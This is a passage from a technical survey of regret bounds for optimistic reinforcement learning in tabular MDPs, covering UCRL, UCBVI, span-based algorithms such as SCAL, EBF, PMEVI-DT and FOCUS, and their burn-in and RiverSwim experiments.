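### UCRL with episodes of fixed length

In the episodic setting, the learner plays K episodes of H steps each, so T = HK. Let V*ₕ(s) be the highest expected total reward from step h to the end of the episode, starting in state s. The regret of an episode is V*₁ in its starting state minus the expected total reward of the policy the learner used. With rewards between 0 and 1, no value exceeds H, and a mistake can reduce the total reward by at most H, because its effect on the state ends at the next reset.

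RL Theory's *Tabular MDPs* gives a version of UCRL for this setting, assuming known rewards. Before each episode, the learner builds L1 sets around its estimated transition probabilities and chooses the policy with the highest value in any plausible model. Finding one best model for all H steps can be hard, so the practical version lets the optimistic model use different plausible probabilities at each step. The learner then needs only one backward pass, from step H to step 1, instead of running value iteration until it converges.

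The proof follows the same steps as the one for UCRL2 but is shorter. Since the policy changes only at resets, it needs neither the doubling rule nor a term for the cost of changing policies. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

H S √(AT), or equivalently H^(3/2) S √(AK),

for large enough K. This is UCRL2's bound with H in place of D.

RL Theory also makes the confidence sets hold for all visit counts at once, but widens them less than UCRL2 does. It assigns visit count n a fraction 1/(n(n+1)) of the allowed failure probability, and these fractions add up to 1. With S = 6, A = 2 and δ = 0.05, the width after 1,142 visits is about 0.20, compared with 1.00 for UCRL2 at step 10,000.

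If we replace the search over models with a bonus of H times the L1 width, the algorithm only needs to do ordinary planning in the estimated model with increased rewards. But the bonus still depends on that width, so the factor S in the regret bound remains.

### Bounding the error for one value function

The L1 width must cover 2^S groups of next states because it limits the error for every possible assignment of values to states. Optimism requires much less. In *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) use this to remove a factor of √S. Their algorithm, UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), computes

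Qₕ(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ p̂(s′|s,a) Vₕ₊₁(s′) + b(s,a)

backwards from the end of the episode. It caps Qₕ(s,a) at H and at its value from the previous episode, sets Vₕ(s) to the largest Qₕ(s,a) in each state, and plays the action that attains it.

Suppose the computed values at step h + 1 are at least V*ₕ₊₁ in every state. Then

Σ p̂ Vₕ₊₁ + b ≥ Σ p̂ V*ₕ₊₁ + b,

and the values at step h are optimistic too if b covers the error Σ (p − p̂) V*ₕ₊₁. The learner does not know V*, but V* does not depend on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality limits this error to order H/√n, with no factor of S.

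The regret proof must still deal with the values V that UCBVI actually computes, which do depend on the data. It splits the model error into

Σ (p̂ − p) V = Σ (p̂ − p) V* + Σ (p̂ − p)(V − V*).

The bonus covers the V* part. In the remainder, the error in a transition probability p after n visits is about √(p/n). Ignoring logarithms, this is at most p/H when the expected number of transitions to that next state, np, is at least H². Such next states therefore add at most 1/H times the expected overestimate at the next step. Over a whole episode, this multiplies the regret by at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is less than e ≈ 2.72.

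Rarer next states add at most about SH²/n per visit. The sum of 1/n over visits to one state-action pair grows only logarithmically, so the total over all SA pairs is of order H²S²A, up to a logarithmic factor. The dependence between values and data therefore still adds to UCBVI's regret, but the added term hardly grows with T. The main term is H√(SAT).

For small MDPs, avoiding the 2^S groups hardly reduces the necessary bonus. If the logarithmic term is 20, a bonus that covers all value functions must be 1.1 times as large as one that covers only V* when S = 6, and 6 times as large when S = 1,000.

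The constants in UCBVI's simple bonus outweigh this saving in most cases. The bonus is 7HL/√n with L = ln(5SAT/δ). For S = 5, A = 2, T = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, it exceeds H until a pair has had about 21,000 visits. Until then, because of the cap, the learner's observations of that pair don't affect its estimated value. The L1 bonus built from RL Theory's width falls below H after 32 visits. With the same A, T and δ, UCBVI's bonus is smaller than the L1 bonus only in MDPs with more than about 30,000 states.

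### Using the variance

The bonus for V* allows for next-state values spread over the whole range from 0 to H at every step, but they cannot be spread that widely at all H steps of an episode. If rewards are deterministic, as Azar and colleagues assume, then by the law of total variance the expected sum of the variances of the next-state values over an episode equals the variance of the episode's total reward. The total reward lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H²/4.

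For H = 100, the total variance over an episode is at most 2,500, or 25 per step on average. A variance of 25 corresponds to a standard deviation of 5, whereas the simple bonus allows for 50 at every step. For example, if a coin toss at the first step decides whether all later rewards are 1 or 0, nearly all the variance comes from that step, and the remaining steps need almost no bonus.

The second version of UCBVI therefore uses a bonus of order √(variance/n), based on Bernstein's inequality. To add up these bonuses, the proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

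Σ √(variance/n) ≤ √(Σ variance) × √(Σ 1/n).

The variances sum to at most order KH² = HT, and the terms 1/n sum to order SA, up to a logarithmic factor. The result is √(HSAT), which is smaller than H√(SAT) by a factor of √H.

The learner has to estimate the variance from its own optimistic values, and this estimate can be misleading. At the start, these values may all equal the cap, so their variance is zero even if V* varies widely. Azar and colleagues add a correction to the bonus to cover the possible difference between the two variances. The correction shrinks as the learner visits the next states more often. For H = 10, S = 5, A = 2 and δ = 0.05, it only begins to fall below its maximum for a next state after about 5 billion episodes. Until then, the total bonus is at least 2.8H/√n, so the variance estimate cannot reduce it fully. This minimum is still far less than the simple bonus.

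### The best possible rate

The following table shows how each regret bound grows when the transition probabilities are the same at every step of the episode. The last column shows how far each bound is from the lower bound for S = 20 and H = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Order of the bonus | Order of the regret | Ratio to the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL with L1 sets | H√(S/n) | HS√(AT) | 45 |
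| UCBVI, simple bonus | H/√n | H√(SAT) | 10 |
| UCBVI, variance bonus | √(variance/n) | √(HSAT) | 1 |
| Lower bound | – | √(HSAT) | 1 |

The minimax rate, the best worst-case regret any algorithm can achieve, is therefore √(HSAT) under this convention. If the transition probabilities may differ from step to step, the rate is H√(SAT). An algorithm with regret H√(SAT) is therefore optimal only when the transition probabilities may differ in this way.

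UCBVI reaches the minimax rate only if SA is at least H, and only after a burn-in of order H³S³A steps, when √(HSAT) overtakes the term H²S²A. The printed constants greatly increase the number of steps needed. For S = 5, A = 2, H = 10 and δ = 0.05, the regret bound for the variance bonus first falls below T after about 14.5 billion steps.

Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, derive smaller bonuses and correct two errors in the original analysis. The original regret bounds omit a factor of e, and the burn-in for the simple bonus should be H²S³A instead of HS³A. In the example above, their simple bonus drops below H after about 2,100 visits instead of 21,000.

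MVP, a newer algorithm, reportedly needs no burn-in to reach the minimax rate but has much larger constants. On RiverSwim with 5 states and H = 10, MVP's regret showed no sign of growing more slowly than T during the test. Both variance-based versions of UCBVI learned, and the tighter bonus reduced regret by a factor of 1.87. The tests were small, with four runs on RiverSwim, but they suggest that constants matter more than burn-in for problems of this size.

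Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms with an explicit model can now reach the optimal rate even when data are very scarce. It is still an open question whether algorithms that store no model can do the same while keeping their memory advantage.

### Every set of models has a matching bonus

In *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Neu and Pike-Burke (2020) prove that linear-programming duality links optimism over models and optimism over values. The bonus for L1 sets is one case of this general result.

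A learner that knows the transition probabilities P can find the optimal values with a linear program. It minimises V₁ in the starting state, subject to

Vₕ(s) ≥ r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) Vₕ₊₁(s′) for every state, action and step.

Every linear program has a dual, a second problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual maximises the expected reward Σ q × r over occupancy measures q, where q is the expected frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair at each step. The constraint is that the frequency of being in a state equals the frequency of arriving there.

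An optimistic learner chooses the model P̃ as well as q. The arrival frequencies then contain the product P̃ × q of two unknowns, which makes the problem non-convex, and duality may fail. Neu and Pike-Burke avoid this by treating the product as a single unknown J(s,a,s′), the expected frequency of a complete transition. The condition that P̃ lies within a distance ε of p̂ becomes a condition on J and q, and it is convex for every norm and for many other distance measures, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Duality therefore holds, and the values satisfy

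Vₕ(s) ≥ r(s,a) + Σ p̂(s′|s,a) Vₕ₊₁(s′) + B(s,a),

where B(s,a) is the largest value of Σ (p − p̂) Vₕ₊₁ over all plausible p. This is the gain from the inner maximisation, so planning with the exact bonus B gives the same optimistic value as searching the set of models. The cap is unnecessary in this case, because the values of a genuine model never exceed the number of remaining steps. An algorithm that replaces B with a simpler upper limit, such as the L1 formula, needs the cap again.

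The regret bound also follows directly from the set. While the true model is plausible, the regret is at most a sum over all visited pairs, plus a term for luck. Each pair adds the most that the set allows the expected next value to rise above its estimate and the most that it allows the value to fall below it. A designer can therefore prove that a set contains the true model and then calculate the bonus separately.

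The shape of the set determines the form of the bonus. If the set limits the χ² distance, which divides each squared error by the estimated probability, to ε, the bonus is at most √(ε × variance), where the variance is that of Vₕ₊₁ under p̂. This resembles UCBVI's main bonus, but ε must be of order S/n for the set to contain the true distribution. This makes the bonus and the regret bound larger than UCBVI's by a factor of √S.

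By duality, each set in this framework has a matching bonus, but a good bonus may correspond to a set that is hard to justify. Neu and Pike-Burke note that a variant of UCBVI corresponds to a set that limits only the error in the direction of the optimistic values. Those values depend on the same data as p̂, which again makes it difficult to prove that the true model lies in the set. Bonuses have a practical advantage in problems with constraints, where OptCMDP-bonus uses them in place of a set of models.

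### Models that are linear in known features

Sets of models remain useful when the learner knows something about the models' structure. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression* (Ayoub, Jia and colleagues, 2020) introduced UCRL-VTR, which assumes that the true transition model is a weighted sum of d known models with unknown weights. In a network of queues, for example, the weights might represent unknown arrival and service rates. After each transition, the algorithm records the value it currently assigns to the next state. It keeps the models that fit all the recorded values nearly as well as the best-fitting model, and plans with the most favourable of them. Like UCBVI, it measures a model's errors by their effect on predicted values, but it uses them to build a set rather than a bonus. Its regret is at most of order d√(H³K), up to logarithmic factors, regardless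 of the number of states and actions, while the lower bound is of order H√(dK).

If the learner knows nothing about the structure, d is S²A, and the bound is much worse than UCBVI's. In experiments on RiverSwim with 3 to 5 states, UCRL-VTR still had lower regret than an optimistic algorithm that fitted the frequencies of the next states. Fitting values worked worse than fitting frequencies when the learner explored through occasional random actions instead of optimism, so the advantage of fitting values depends on how the learner explores. Optimistic planning is also intractable for general families of models, which limits the method to families whose structure makes planning tractable.

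### How likely is a very bad run?

The regret bounds so far hold with probability 1 − δ for a δ chosen in advance. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the regret could still be as high as HK with a probability of up to one in a million. Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, instead bound the probability that the regret exceeds x for a range of x. They cite bandit research showing that algorithms tuned for the lowest expected regret can have a surprisingly high probability of very large losses.

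Their version of UCBVI uses the L1 bonus, with the logarithm replaced by μK^α. The user chooses μ > 0 and α between 0 and 1, and a larger α means more exploration. The analysis assumes a gap: in every state and at every step, each suboptimal action is worth less than the best one by at least some positive amount. The expected regret is then at most of order

H³SA(S + K^α)/gap.

For x well above this level, the bound on the probability that regret exceeds x falls roughly like exp(−x²/(H³K)), as in a normal distribution. Beyond about H^(3/2) K^((1+α)/2), the bound stops falling and stays near exp(−K^α), which is the probability that the confidence sets fail. (These powers of H come from the theorem, but the paper's proof sketch gives higher ones.) A second version does not need K in advance, and its bound keeps falling with x, roughly like exp(−(x/H)^α).

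With K = 1,000,000, μ = 1 and α = ½, the probability that the confidence sets ever fail is at most SAHK × e⁻²⁰⁰⁰, which is negligible for any realistic problem. But the bound on the expected regret then grows like K^α = √K, at least as fast as UCBVI's worst-case bound, while existing algorithms achieve logarithmic growth when there is a gap. For this K, √K is 1,000 and log K is about 14. A smaller α makes the bound grow more slowly but gives weaker protection against very bad runs. Khodadadian and Moharrami find the same trade-off for an optimistic form of Q-learning, which updates its value estimates directly and stores no transition model.

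## How was the gap between the upper and lower bounds closed?

Apart from constants and logarithms, UCRL2's regret bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(DS). Some researchers narrowed the confidence sets, which removed √D and, in many MDPs, most of √S. Others replaced the diameter with the span of the optimal bias and used information about the bias to restrict the learner's optimism. This second approach closed the gap in 2019, though with an algorithm that has no known efficient implementation. An efficient algorithm that also closes the gap followed in 2024.

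### Kullback–Leibler and Bernstein sets

KL-UCRL, the algorithm of Filippi and colleagues, replaces the L1 distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(p̂, p) = Σ p̂(s′) log(p̂(s′)/p(s′)).

The set contains every p for which the divergence is at most C/n, where n is the number of visits and C is of order S, up to logarithmic factors. If p gives probability zero to a transition that the learner has observed, the divergence is infinite, so the set excludes p. If p gives total probability x to next states that the learner has never observed and scales down the other probabilities by the same factor, the divergence is −log(1 − x). So x can be at most about C/n, while the L1 limit shrinks only as 1/√n.

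The original regret bound for KL-UCRL is still of order DS√(AT). A 2018 analysis, *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs*, replaced it with

(D + √(S × Σ V(s,a))) × √T,

where V(s,a) is the variance of the next state's optimal bias. It requires every policy to visit every state. The worst case is again DS√(AT), as Zamir and colleagues point out. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* lists S√(DAT) instead, but that looks too low. The sum gives every state-action pair the same weight, however rarely the learner visits it, and many rarely visited pairs can have a variance of order D².

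UCRL2B, the version of UCRL2 that Fruit and colleagues analyse, puts a separate interval around each transition probability:

|p̃(s′) − p̂(s′)| ≤ 2√(p̂(s′)(1 − p̂(s′)) L/n) + 6L/n, with L = log(6SAn/δ).

This is an empirical Bernstein bound. Its main term contains the estimated variance, which is zero for a transition the learner has never observed. The next table compares this bound with UCRL2's L1 set for S = 6, A = 2 and δ = 0.05 at step 10,000.

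| Visits | Observed transitions to s′ | Highest plausible probability, L1 | Highest plausible probability, Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,142 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.019 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.040 |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.74 | 0.575 |

After 5,000 visits, UCRL2B's Bernstein interval is about 13 times narrower than UCRL2's interval for a transition that never occurred, but only about 3 times narrower for one that occurred half the time. UCRL2B needs about 9,900 visits to lower its upper bound on the probability of an unseen transition to 0.01. UCRL2 needs at least 4.1 million, because the logarithm in its interval keeps growing over such a long run.

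Narrower intervals alone did not remove the extra factor of √D. A 2018 analysis with Bernstein intervals still gave a regret bound of D√(ΓSAT), where Γ is the largest number of possible next states. Fruit and colleagues reached √(DΓSAT) by also using the variance of the values in the proof. For each visited state, they subtract the estimated average value of the next states from each next state's value. The errors for one state-action pair then add up to at most about √(Γ × variance/n).

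The factor √Γ comes from bounding the error in each transition probability separately. Suppose 16 next states are equally likely, half worth 1 more than the average and half worth 1 less. The estimated value of the next state from n samples has a standard error of 1/√n, because errors in different transition probabilities partly cancel. Adding the absolute values of the 16 errors instead gives about 4/√n.

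Jaksch and colleagues' lower bound uses MDPs in which each action has at most two possible next states, so UCRL2B's guarantee already matches the lower bound on those MDPs in long runs, up to logarithmic factors. The open question was whether MDPs with many possible next states are really harder.

### Planning over fewer next states

Even with narrow intervals, extended value iteration can give a little probability to every valuable state that the learner has never observed after a state-action pair, and with 100 states these small amounts add up. UCRL3, the algorithm of Bourel and colleagues, therefore plans over a shorter list of next states. The list starts with the observed states and the state with the highest value. UCRL3 then adds states, the most valuable first, until those left out could contribute only a small amount to the expected value. The optimistic average reward may now fall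 slightly short of ρ*, which adds a term of order T^(1/3) to the regret bound.

The main part of the bound is of order

(D + √(Σ max(D_s² L(s,a), 1))) × √T, with the sum over all state-action pairs.

The local diameter D_s covers only trips between states that can directly follow s. L(s,a) is an effective number of next states, defined as (Σ √(p(1−p)))², where the sum is over the probability p of each next state after taking action a in s. It is always below the actual number of possible next states.

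In RiverSwim, each action moves the swimmer by at most one state. Lengthening the river from 6 to 100 states raises the diameter from 15 to 328, but the largest local diameter stays at about 6.7. With 100 states, the factor multiplying √T in the regret bound is about 46,400 for UCRL2 and 408 for UCRL3, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the worst case, where D_s equals D and L is close to S, UCRL3's bound has the same order as UCRL2's, DS√(AT).

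### The disputed claim of UCRL-V

In *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019) claimed to close the gap with narrower confidence sets alone. Their algorithm, UCRL-V, applies a Bernstein bound to every group of next states. Each state-action pair has 2^S such groups, but the planner needs to check only S of them because the widths have a property called submodularity. UCRL-V also ends phases earlier. It divides each pair's new visits by its earlier visits and ends the phase when the sum of these ratios reaches 1. The stated regret bound is 1,024 × √(DSAT), times logarithmic factors, and the learner needs no prior knowledge.

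Later papers do not treat this result as established. According to *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, tighter confidence sets never improved on S√(DAT), and EBF, an algorithm discussed below, is the only earlier method with the optimal rate. Zamir and colleagues leave UCRL-V out of their comparison, as does *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. None of these papers gives a reason.

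The printed definition of UCRL-V gives grounds for doubt because it divides the allowed failure probability as if each state-action pair had only S groups of next states, although its condition covers all 2^S. Suppose S = 200, A = 2 and δ = 0.05, and a pair's 200 next states are equally likely. After 10,000 visits by step 1,000,000, a plausible model may exceed the observed frequency of a group containing half the states by about 0.036. But about half the states will have come up less often than expected, and their combined frequency will be about 0.056 below their true probability, so the true model almost certainly violates the condition. This does not show that the regret bound is false, because the planner uses only S groups. However, it picks them by sorting the states by value, and those values depend on the same data.

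An earlier claim to have removed √S was wrong. In 2017, Agrawal and Jia published a bound of D√(SAT) for a form of posterior sampling, which draws models at random according to how well they fit the data. Zhang and Ji found a mistake in the proof's bound on the error of the observed frequencies. According to Bourel and colleagues, correcting it returns the bound to order DS√(AT).

### From the diameter to the span

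One alternative to the diameter is Dai and Walter's maximum expected hitting cost, which counts missed reward instead of steps:

max over s ≠ s′ of min over policies π of E[sum of (1 − reward) on the way from s to s′ under π].

A trip of 1,000 steps with a reward of 0.99 each counts as 1,000 toward the diameter but only 10 toward the hitting cost, which measures missed reward. UCRL2's proof uses D only to bound this missed reward, so the hitting cost can replace D in the regret bound without changing the algorithm. In the two-state example, this lowers the factor in the bound from 10 to 6⅔.

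The span is smaller still, at 4 in that example, but using it requires a different algorithm. Bartlett and Tewari's REGAL takes a known upper bound c on the span as input. It chooses the model with the highest average reward among the plausible models whose bias span is at most c. Its regret is at most of order cS√(AT).

Unlike UCRL2, REGAL also works when the MDP contains states that no policy can reach, as long as the learner can travel between all the others. Because of the limit c, an unseen state is worth at most c more than any other, so the possibility of reaching it matters less as the plausible probability of doing so shrinks.

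REGAL has no known efficient implementation. A variant, REGAL.D, was meant to work without knowing c by subtracting a penalty proportional to the span from each model's average reward. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) found a mistake in REGAL.D's proof. The algorithm sets the penalty using a guess of how long the phase will last, but the proof treats the guess as the actual length. Suppose the guess is 1,024 steps and the penalty per step is k/√1,024 = k/32 for some constant k. If the phase ends after 64 steps, the total penalty is only 64 × k/32 = 2k, while the model error can be as large as k√64 = 8k. The proof fails because it requires the penalty to be at least as large as the error.

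### Clipping the values

SCAL, published in 2018, made the constraint on the span practical. It uses extended value iteration, but after each update it lowers any value that exceeds the smallest value by more than c:

clipped u(s) = min(u(s), min over all states of u + c).

With c = 5, for example, clipping changes the values (10, 6, 0) to (5, 5, 0). Clipping preserves optimism if the true span is at most c. If u is at least as large as the true values in every state, its minimum is at least the true minimum, so its minimum plus c is at least the true value of every state.

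SCAL's regret is at most of order c√(ΓSAT), where c is an upper bound on the span. This replaces the diameter with the span, but it is still larger than the lower bound by factors of √c and √Γ.

### Estimating the bias

If the learner knew the optimal bias h*, it could treat the MDP as S separate bandit problems, one per state. An action's score would be the immediate reward plus the bias of the next state, and the action with the highest average score would be optimal. As in UCBVI, the confidence bound would have to cover only one fixed set of values. Zhang and Ji's algorithm EBF ("estimate the bias function") is designed to approximate this situation.

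EBF estimates differences in bias from trips between states. If the learner follows an optimal policy from s until it first reaches s′, the sum of (reward − ρ*) over the trip equals h*(s) − h*(s′) on average. In the two-state example, the trip from low to high takes 6⅔ steps on average and earns no reward, so the average sum is 6⅔ × (0 − 0.6) = −4, which equals h*(low) − h*(high).

A real learner does not know ρ* and often chooses worse actions, so EBF uses the average reward observed so far and allows for an error proportional to the regret of a REGAL-type algorithm. If the learner has moved directly from s to s′ N times in a run of T steps, it knows the difference in bias between the two states to within about cS√(AT)/N. This bound is almost useless for a rare transition, but rare next states have little influence on an expected value. Zhang and Ji show that the remaining error adds less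 than order √T to the regret.

An existing, weaker guarantee bounds the regret at order cS√(AT). Regret this low allows the learner to estimate the bias, and using that estimate reduces the regret to order √(cSAT), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

EBF still needs c as an input. It also has to search for the best combination of policy, transition probabilities, bias and average reward, and no efficient method for this search is known. EBF showed how small the regret can be in theory, but it is not usable in practice.

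### PMEVI-DT

Boone and Zhang's PMEVI-DT (2024) has the same order of regret, plans in polynomial time and needs no prior knowledge. The name stands for "projected mitigated extended value iteration" with the doubling trick. At the start of each phase, the algorithm estimates the difference in bias between every pair of states, using trips in both directions between them. These estimates, together with a general limit of T^(1/5) on the span, define a set of plausible bias functions.

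Suppose the learner in the two-state example has played fast for almost all of a million steps, and so has switched between the states about 120,000 times. If the optimistic average reward is 0.692, as in the earlier example, and δ = 0.05, the learner estimates that high is worth about 4 more than low, with an error of at most 2.3. The difference is therefore between 1.7 and 6.3, whereas the general limit alone would allow any difference up to 15.8.

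PMEVI-DT uses this set in two ways after each ordinary update of extended value iteration or during it:

- Mitigation caps the gain from choosing favourable transition probabilities. The expected value of the next state may exceed its estimate by at most a Bernstein bound that holds for every plausible bias. Calculating the tightest such bound can be NP-hard, so PMEVI-DT uses a somewhat larger one that is easy to compute.
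- Projection then lowers the values until their differences fit the set of plausible biases. This requires one linear program per state.

The method works with almost any reasonable confidence sets, even UCRL2's wide L1 sets, which is surprising after a decade of work on narrowing them. The cap on the expected next value prevents most of the sets' excess width from increasing the growth rate of the regret.

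The analysis is circular in a useful way. The accuracy of the bias estimates depends on the regret, and the regret depends on their accuracy, so the proof arrives at an inequality of the form

regret ≤ β + α√regret,

where β is of order √(sp(h*)SAT). Solving it gives a regret of order β in the long run, because the term with α grows more slowly.

The slower terms are large, however. For any span of at most c, and T of at least c⁵, the full bound is of order

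√(cSAT) + c S^(5/2) A^(3/2) T^(9/20), up to logarithms.

The powers of T differ by only 1/20, so the first term exceeds the second only when T is very large. Setting the two terms equal gives T^(1/20) = c^(1/2) S² A, or T = c¹⁰ S⁴⁰ A²⁰. This is the burn-in, the number of steps before the regret bound reaches the best possible rate.

### FOCUS

In March 2026, Zamir and colleagues greatly reduced the burn-in with FOCUS ("fully optimizing clipped UCB solver"), an algorithm that does not estimate the bias. It combines SCAL's clipping with a variance-based bonus of the kind used in episodic problems. FOCUS plans with the estimated transition probabilities, adds the bonus to each action's value, and clips the values at c above the smallest. Like UCRL2, it computes a new policy when the number of visits to some state-action pair doubles.

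FOCUS plans with slightly discounted rewards, using a discount factor of γ = 1 − 1/T. When T is a million steps, a reward one step later counts 0.999999 times as much. Discounting guarantees that value iteration converges, and it changes the regret by no more than about twice the span.

Earlier bonus algorithms for discounted problems made one update per time step, starting from the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). With γ this close to 1, the starting value is T, and it takes on the order of T updates to bring the values down to what the data support. FOCUS repeats the update until the values have practically converged before acting on them. The "fully optimizing" in its name refers to this repetition, which keeps the large starting value out of the regret bound.

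If the learner knows the span and sets c to twice that number, the regret is at most of order

√(Var × SA) + Γ sp(h*) SA, up to logarithms.

Var is the sum of the variances of the next state's optimal value over the whole run. It is never much larger than sp(h*) × T, so the bound achieves the optimal worst-case rate, but it can be far smaller. In the two-state example, the optimal policy has an average variance of 1.68 per step, while the span is 4. In an MDP without randomness, Var is zero and the regret hardly grows with T. The 2018 bound for KL-UCRL also depends on variances, but it has a D√T term that remains even when nothing is random.

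A learner that does not know the span sets c = √(T/(S³A)), which is about 48 for a million steps with S = 6 and A = 2. Because Γ is at most S, the additional term ΓcSA is then at most √(SAT) and does not change the leading rate. But the guarantee holds only if c exceeds the true span, up to a constant, which requires at least on the order of sp(h*)² S³A steps.

The resulting rate is √((sp(h*) + 1)SAT). The added 1 matters only if the span is well below 1, and a somewhat smaller c removes it in long runs but makes the additional terms slightly larger. This works when the rewards are known, as FOCUS assumes. If the learner also has to estimate random rewards, the added 1 is necessary, because an MDP can have a span of zero and still contain a bandit problem, as *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* points out. If the next state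 is random regardless of the action, and the best action in every state is equally good, then no state is better than another, but the learner must still find those actions.

### Why knowing the span helps

Zamir and colleagues prove that the additional term must grow with the square of the span when the learner does not know the span. Their proof uses two MDPs that the learner cannot tell apart until it reaches a remote state.

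In state 1, "stay" gives a reward of ½, while "leave" gives 0 and leads to state 2 with probability 1/B. In state 2, "stay" gives a reward of 1. In the first MDP, it also keeps the learner in state 2, so the best average reward is 1 and the span is B. In the second MDP, it returns the learner to state 1, so leaving state 1 is never worthwhile, and the best average reward and the span are both ½.

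Let B = 10,000 and T = 1,000,000 steps, and ignore constants and the factors S and A. Suppose an algorithm's regret is at most √(span × T) + span in every MDP. In the first MDP, this bound is 100,000 + 10,000 = 110,000. A learner that never finds state 2 has a regret of 500,000 there, so the algorithm must find it with a probability of at least 78%. That takes about 7,800 attempts on average, each of which adds ½ to the regret in the second MDP. The regret there is therefore about 3,900, but the bound is only about 708.

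If the additional term is the square of the span, the regret guarantee for the first MDP is 100 million. Regret over a million steps can't exceed a million, so this guarantee doesn't force the learner to explore. If the learner knows from the start that the span is at most ½, it can rule out the first MDP without leaving state 1.

The difficulty arises because the learner must travel to a state before it can try an action there. With a simulator that returns a sample for any state and action on request, the learner could try "stay" in state 2 at once. Zurek and Chen (2026) study this setting in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*. Estimating the MDP and solving the estimate finds a policy within ε of the optimum from on the order of SAD log(SA/δ)/ε² samples, without knowing D. They prove that no method that fixes its sample counts in advance can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Earlier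 work had shown that a learner with a simulator can also achieve the optimal span-based rate, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing the span.

### The burn-in in numbers

The table compares the algorithms for the average-reward problem, where c is a known upper bound on the span. The last column gives the burn-in for S = 6 and A = 2, with the span and c both equal to 5, ignoring constants and logarithms. A dash means that the proven bound never reaches the optimal worst-case rate.

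| Algorithm | Order of the regret bound | Must know a limit on the span | Efficient planning | Burn-in in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | DS√(AT) | no | yes | – |
| KL-UCRL | DS√(AT) in the worst case | no | yes | – |
| UCRL2B | √(DΓSAT) | no | yes | – |
| UCRL3 | (D + √(Σ max(D_s² L, 1)))√T | no | yes | – |
| UCRL-V | √(DSAT), disputed | no | yes | – |
| REGAL | cS√(AT) | yes | no | – |
| SCAL | c√(ΓSAT) | yes | yes | – |
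| EBF | √(cSAT) | yes | no | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| PMEVI-DT | √(sp(h*)SAT) | no | yes | 1.4 × 10⁴⁴ |
| FOCUS, known span | √(sp(h*)SAT) | yes | yes | 2,160 |
| FOCUS, unknown span | √((sp(h*) + 1)SAT) | no | yes | 10,800 |

At a billion steps per second, PMEVI-DT would need about 4 × 10²⁷ years to complete its burn-in. It can still learn before then, but its guarantee is weaker than the optimal rate.

The figure of 2,160 steps for FOCUS should not be taken literally either. The algorithm's bonus is at least 32cU/n, where n is the number of visits to a state-action pair, U is a logarithm of about 17 here, and c is 10 because FOCUS clips at twice the span. If the learner spreads 2,160 steps evenly over the 12 pairs, each has 180 visits and a bonus of about 30. That is three times the largest difference in value that clipping allows, so the learner can hardly have begun to exploit what it knows. The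 bonus falls below 10 only after about 550 visits per pair, or 6,600 steps. Constants of this size matter when comparing FOCUS with a good heuristic, but they cannot explain the gap of 40 orders of magnitude between FOCUS and PMEVI-DT.

Some burn-in is unavoidable even for a learner that knows the span. Zamir and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is an MDP with diameter at most D in which it loses at least a quarter of the maximum possible reward during the first DSA/32 steps. When the span is known, the additional term of FOCUS is of order sp(h*)S²A in the worst case, which is a factor of S above the lower limit of sp(h*)SA. They conjecture that this factor can be removed, but expect this to be hard, because the technique that removed it in episodic problems does not work in a run without resets.

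## How do UCRL2 and its successors perform in experiments, and where do they fail?

Bourel and colleagues wrote in 2020 that UCRL2 and its variants were still mostly theoretical, because even in simple environments they explored for a long time before their regret levelled off. The usual test is RiverSwim, a row of six states where a swimmer moves left with the current or right against it.

### RiverSwim

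*(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) uses a version that later papers adopted. Swimming left always works. Swimming right has these probabilities:

| State | One state left | No movement | One state right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftmost | – | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Four middle states | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Rightmost | 0.40 | 0.60 | – |

Swimming left in the leftmost state gives a reward of 0.005, swimming right in the rightmost state gives 1, and everything else gives 0. A swimmer who always goes right spends 43% of the time in the rightmost state and so earns 0.43 per step, while one who always goes left earns 0.005 per step.

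RiverSwim is hard because the large reward lies at the end of a long series of unrewarded choices, and a few wrong ones undo the progress. A learner that always swims right takes 14.7 steps on average to get from the left end to the right, and this average is the diameter. A learner that tosses a coin to choose each direction needs about 735. With 25 states, always swimming right takes 78 steps and tossing a coin takes about 870 billion, so random exploration is impractical.

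### Results from 2019, 2020 and 2025

In 2019, Tossou and colleagues compared UCRL-V with UCRL2, KL-UCRL and TSDE, a form of posterior sampling, in 40 runs of 2²⁴ steps (about 16.8 million). They made RiverSwim harder by changing the rewards to 0.208 at the left end and 0.5 at the right. Always swimming right then earns about 0.214 per step. A learner that stays at the left end therefore loses about 0.006 per step, which adds up to about 106,000 over a run. They also tested the algorithms on a bandit whose two arms have means of 0.816 and 0.8, and on two 20-state chains called GameOfSkill.

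In GameOfSkill, moving left always works and moving right works with probability 1/25. The reward per step is 0.8 at the left end and 0.9 at the right end. Crossing the chain takes 475 steps on average. The learner gives up about 380 in reward while crossing and recovers it within 3,800 steps at the right end. A learner that never crosses loses about 1.7 million in reward over the run. In the second version, one move left sends the learner back to the start.

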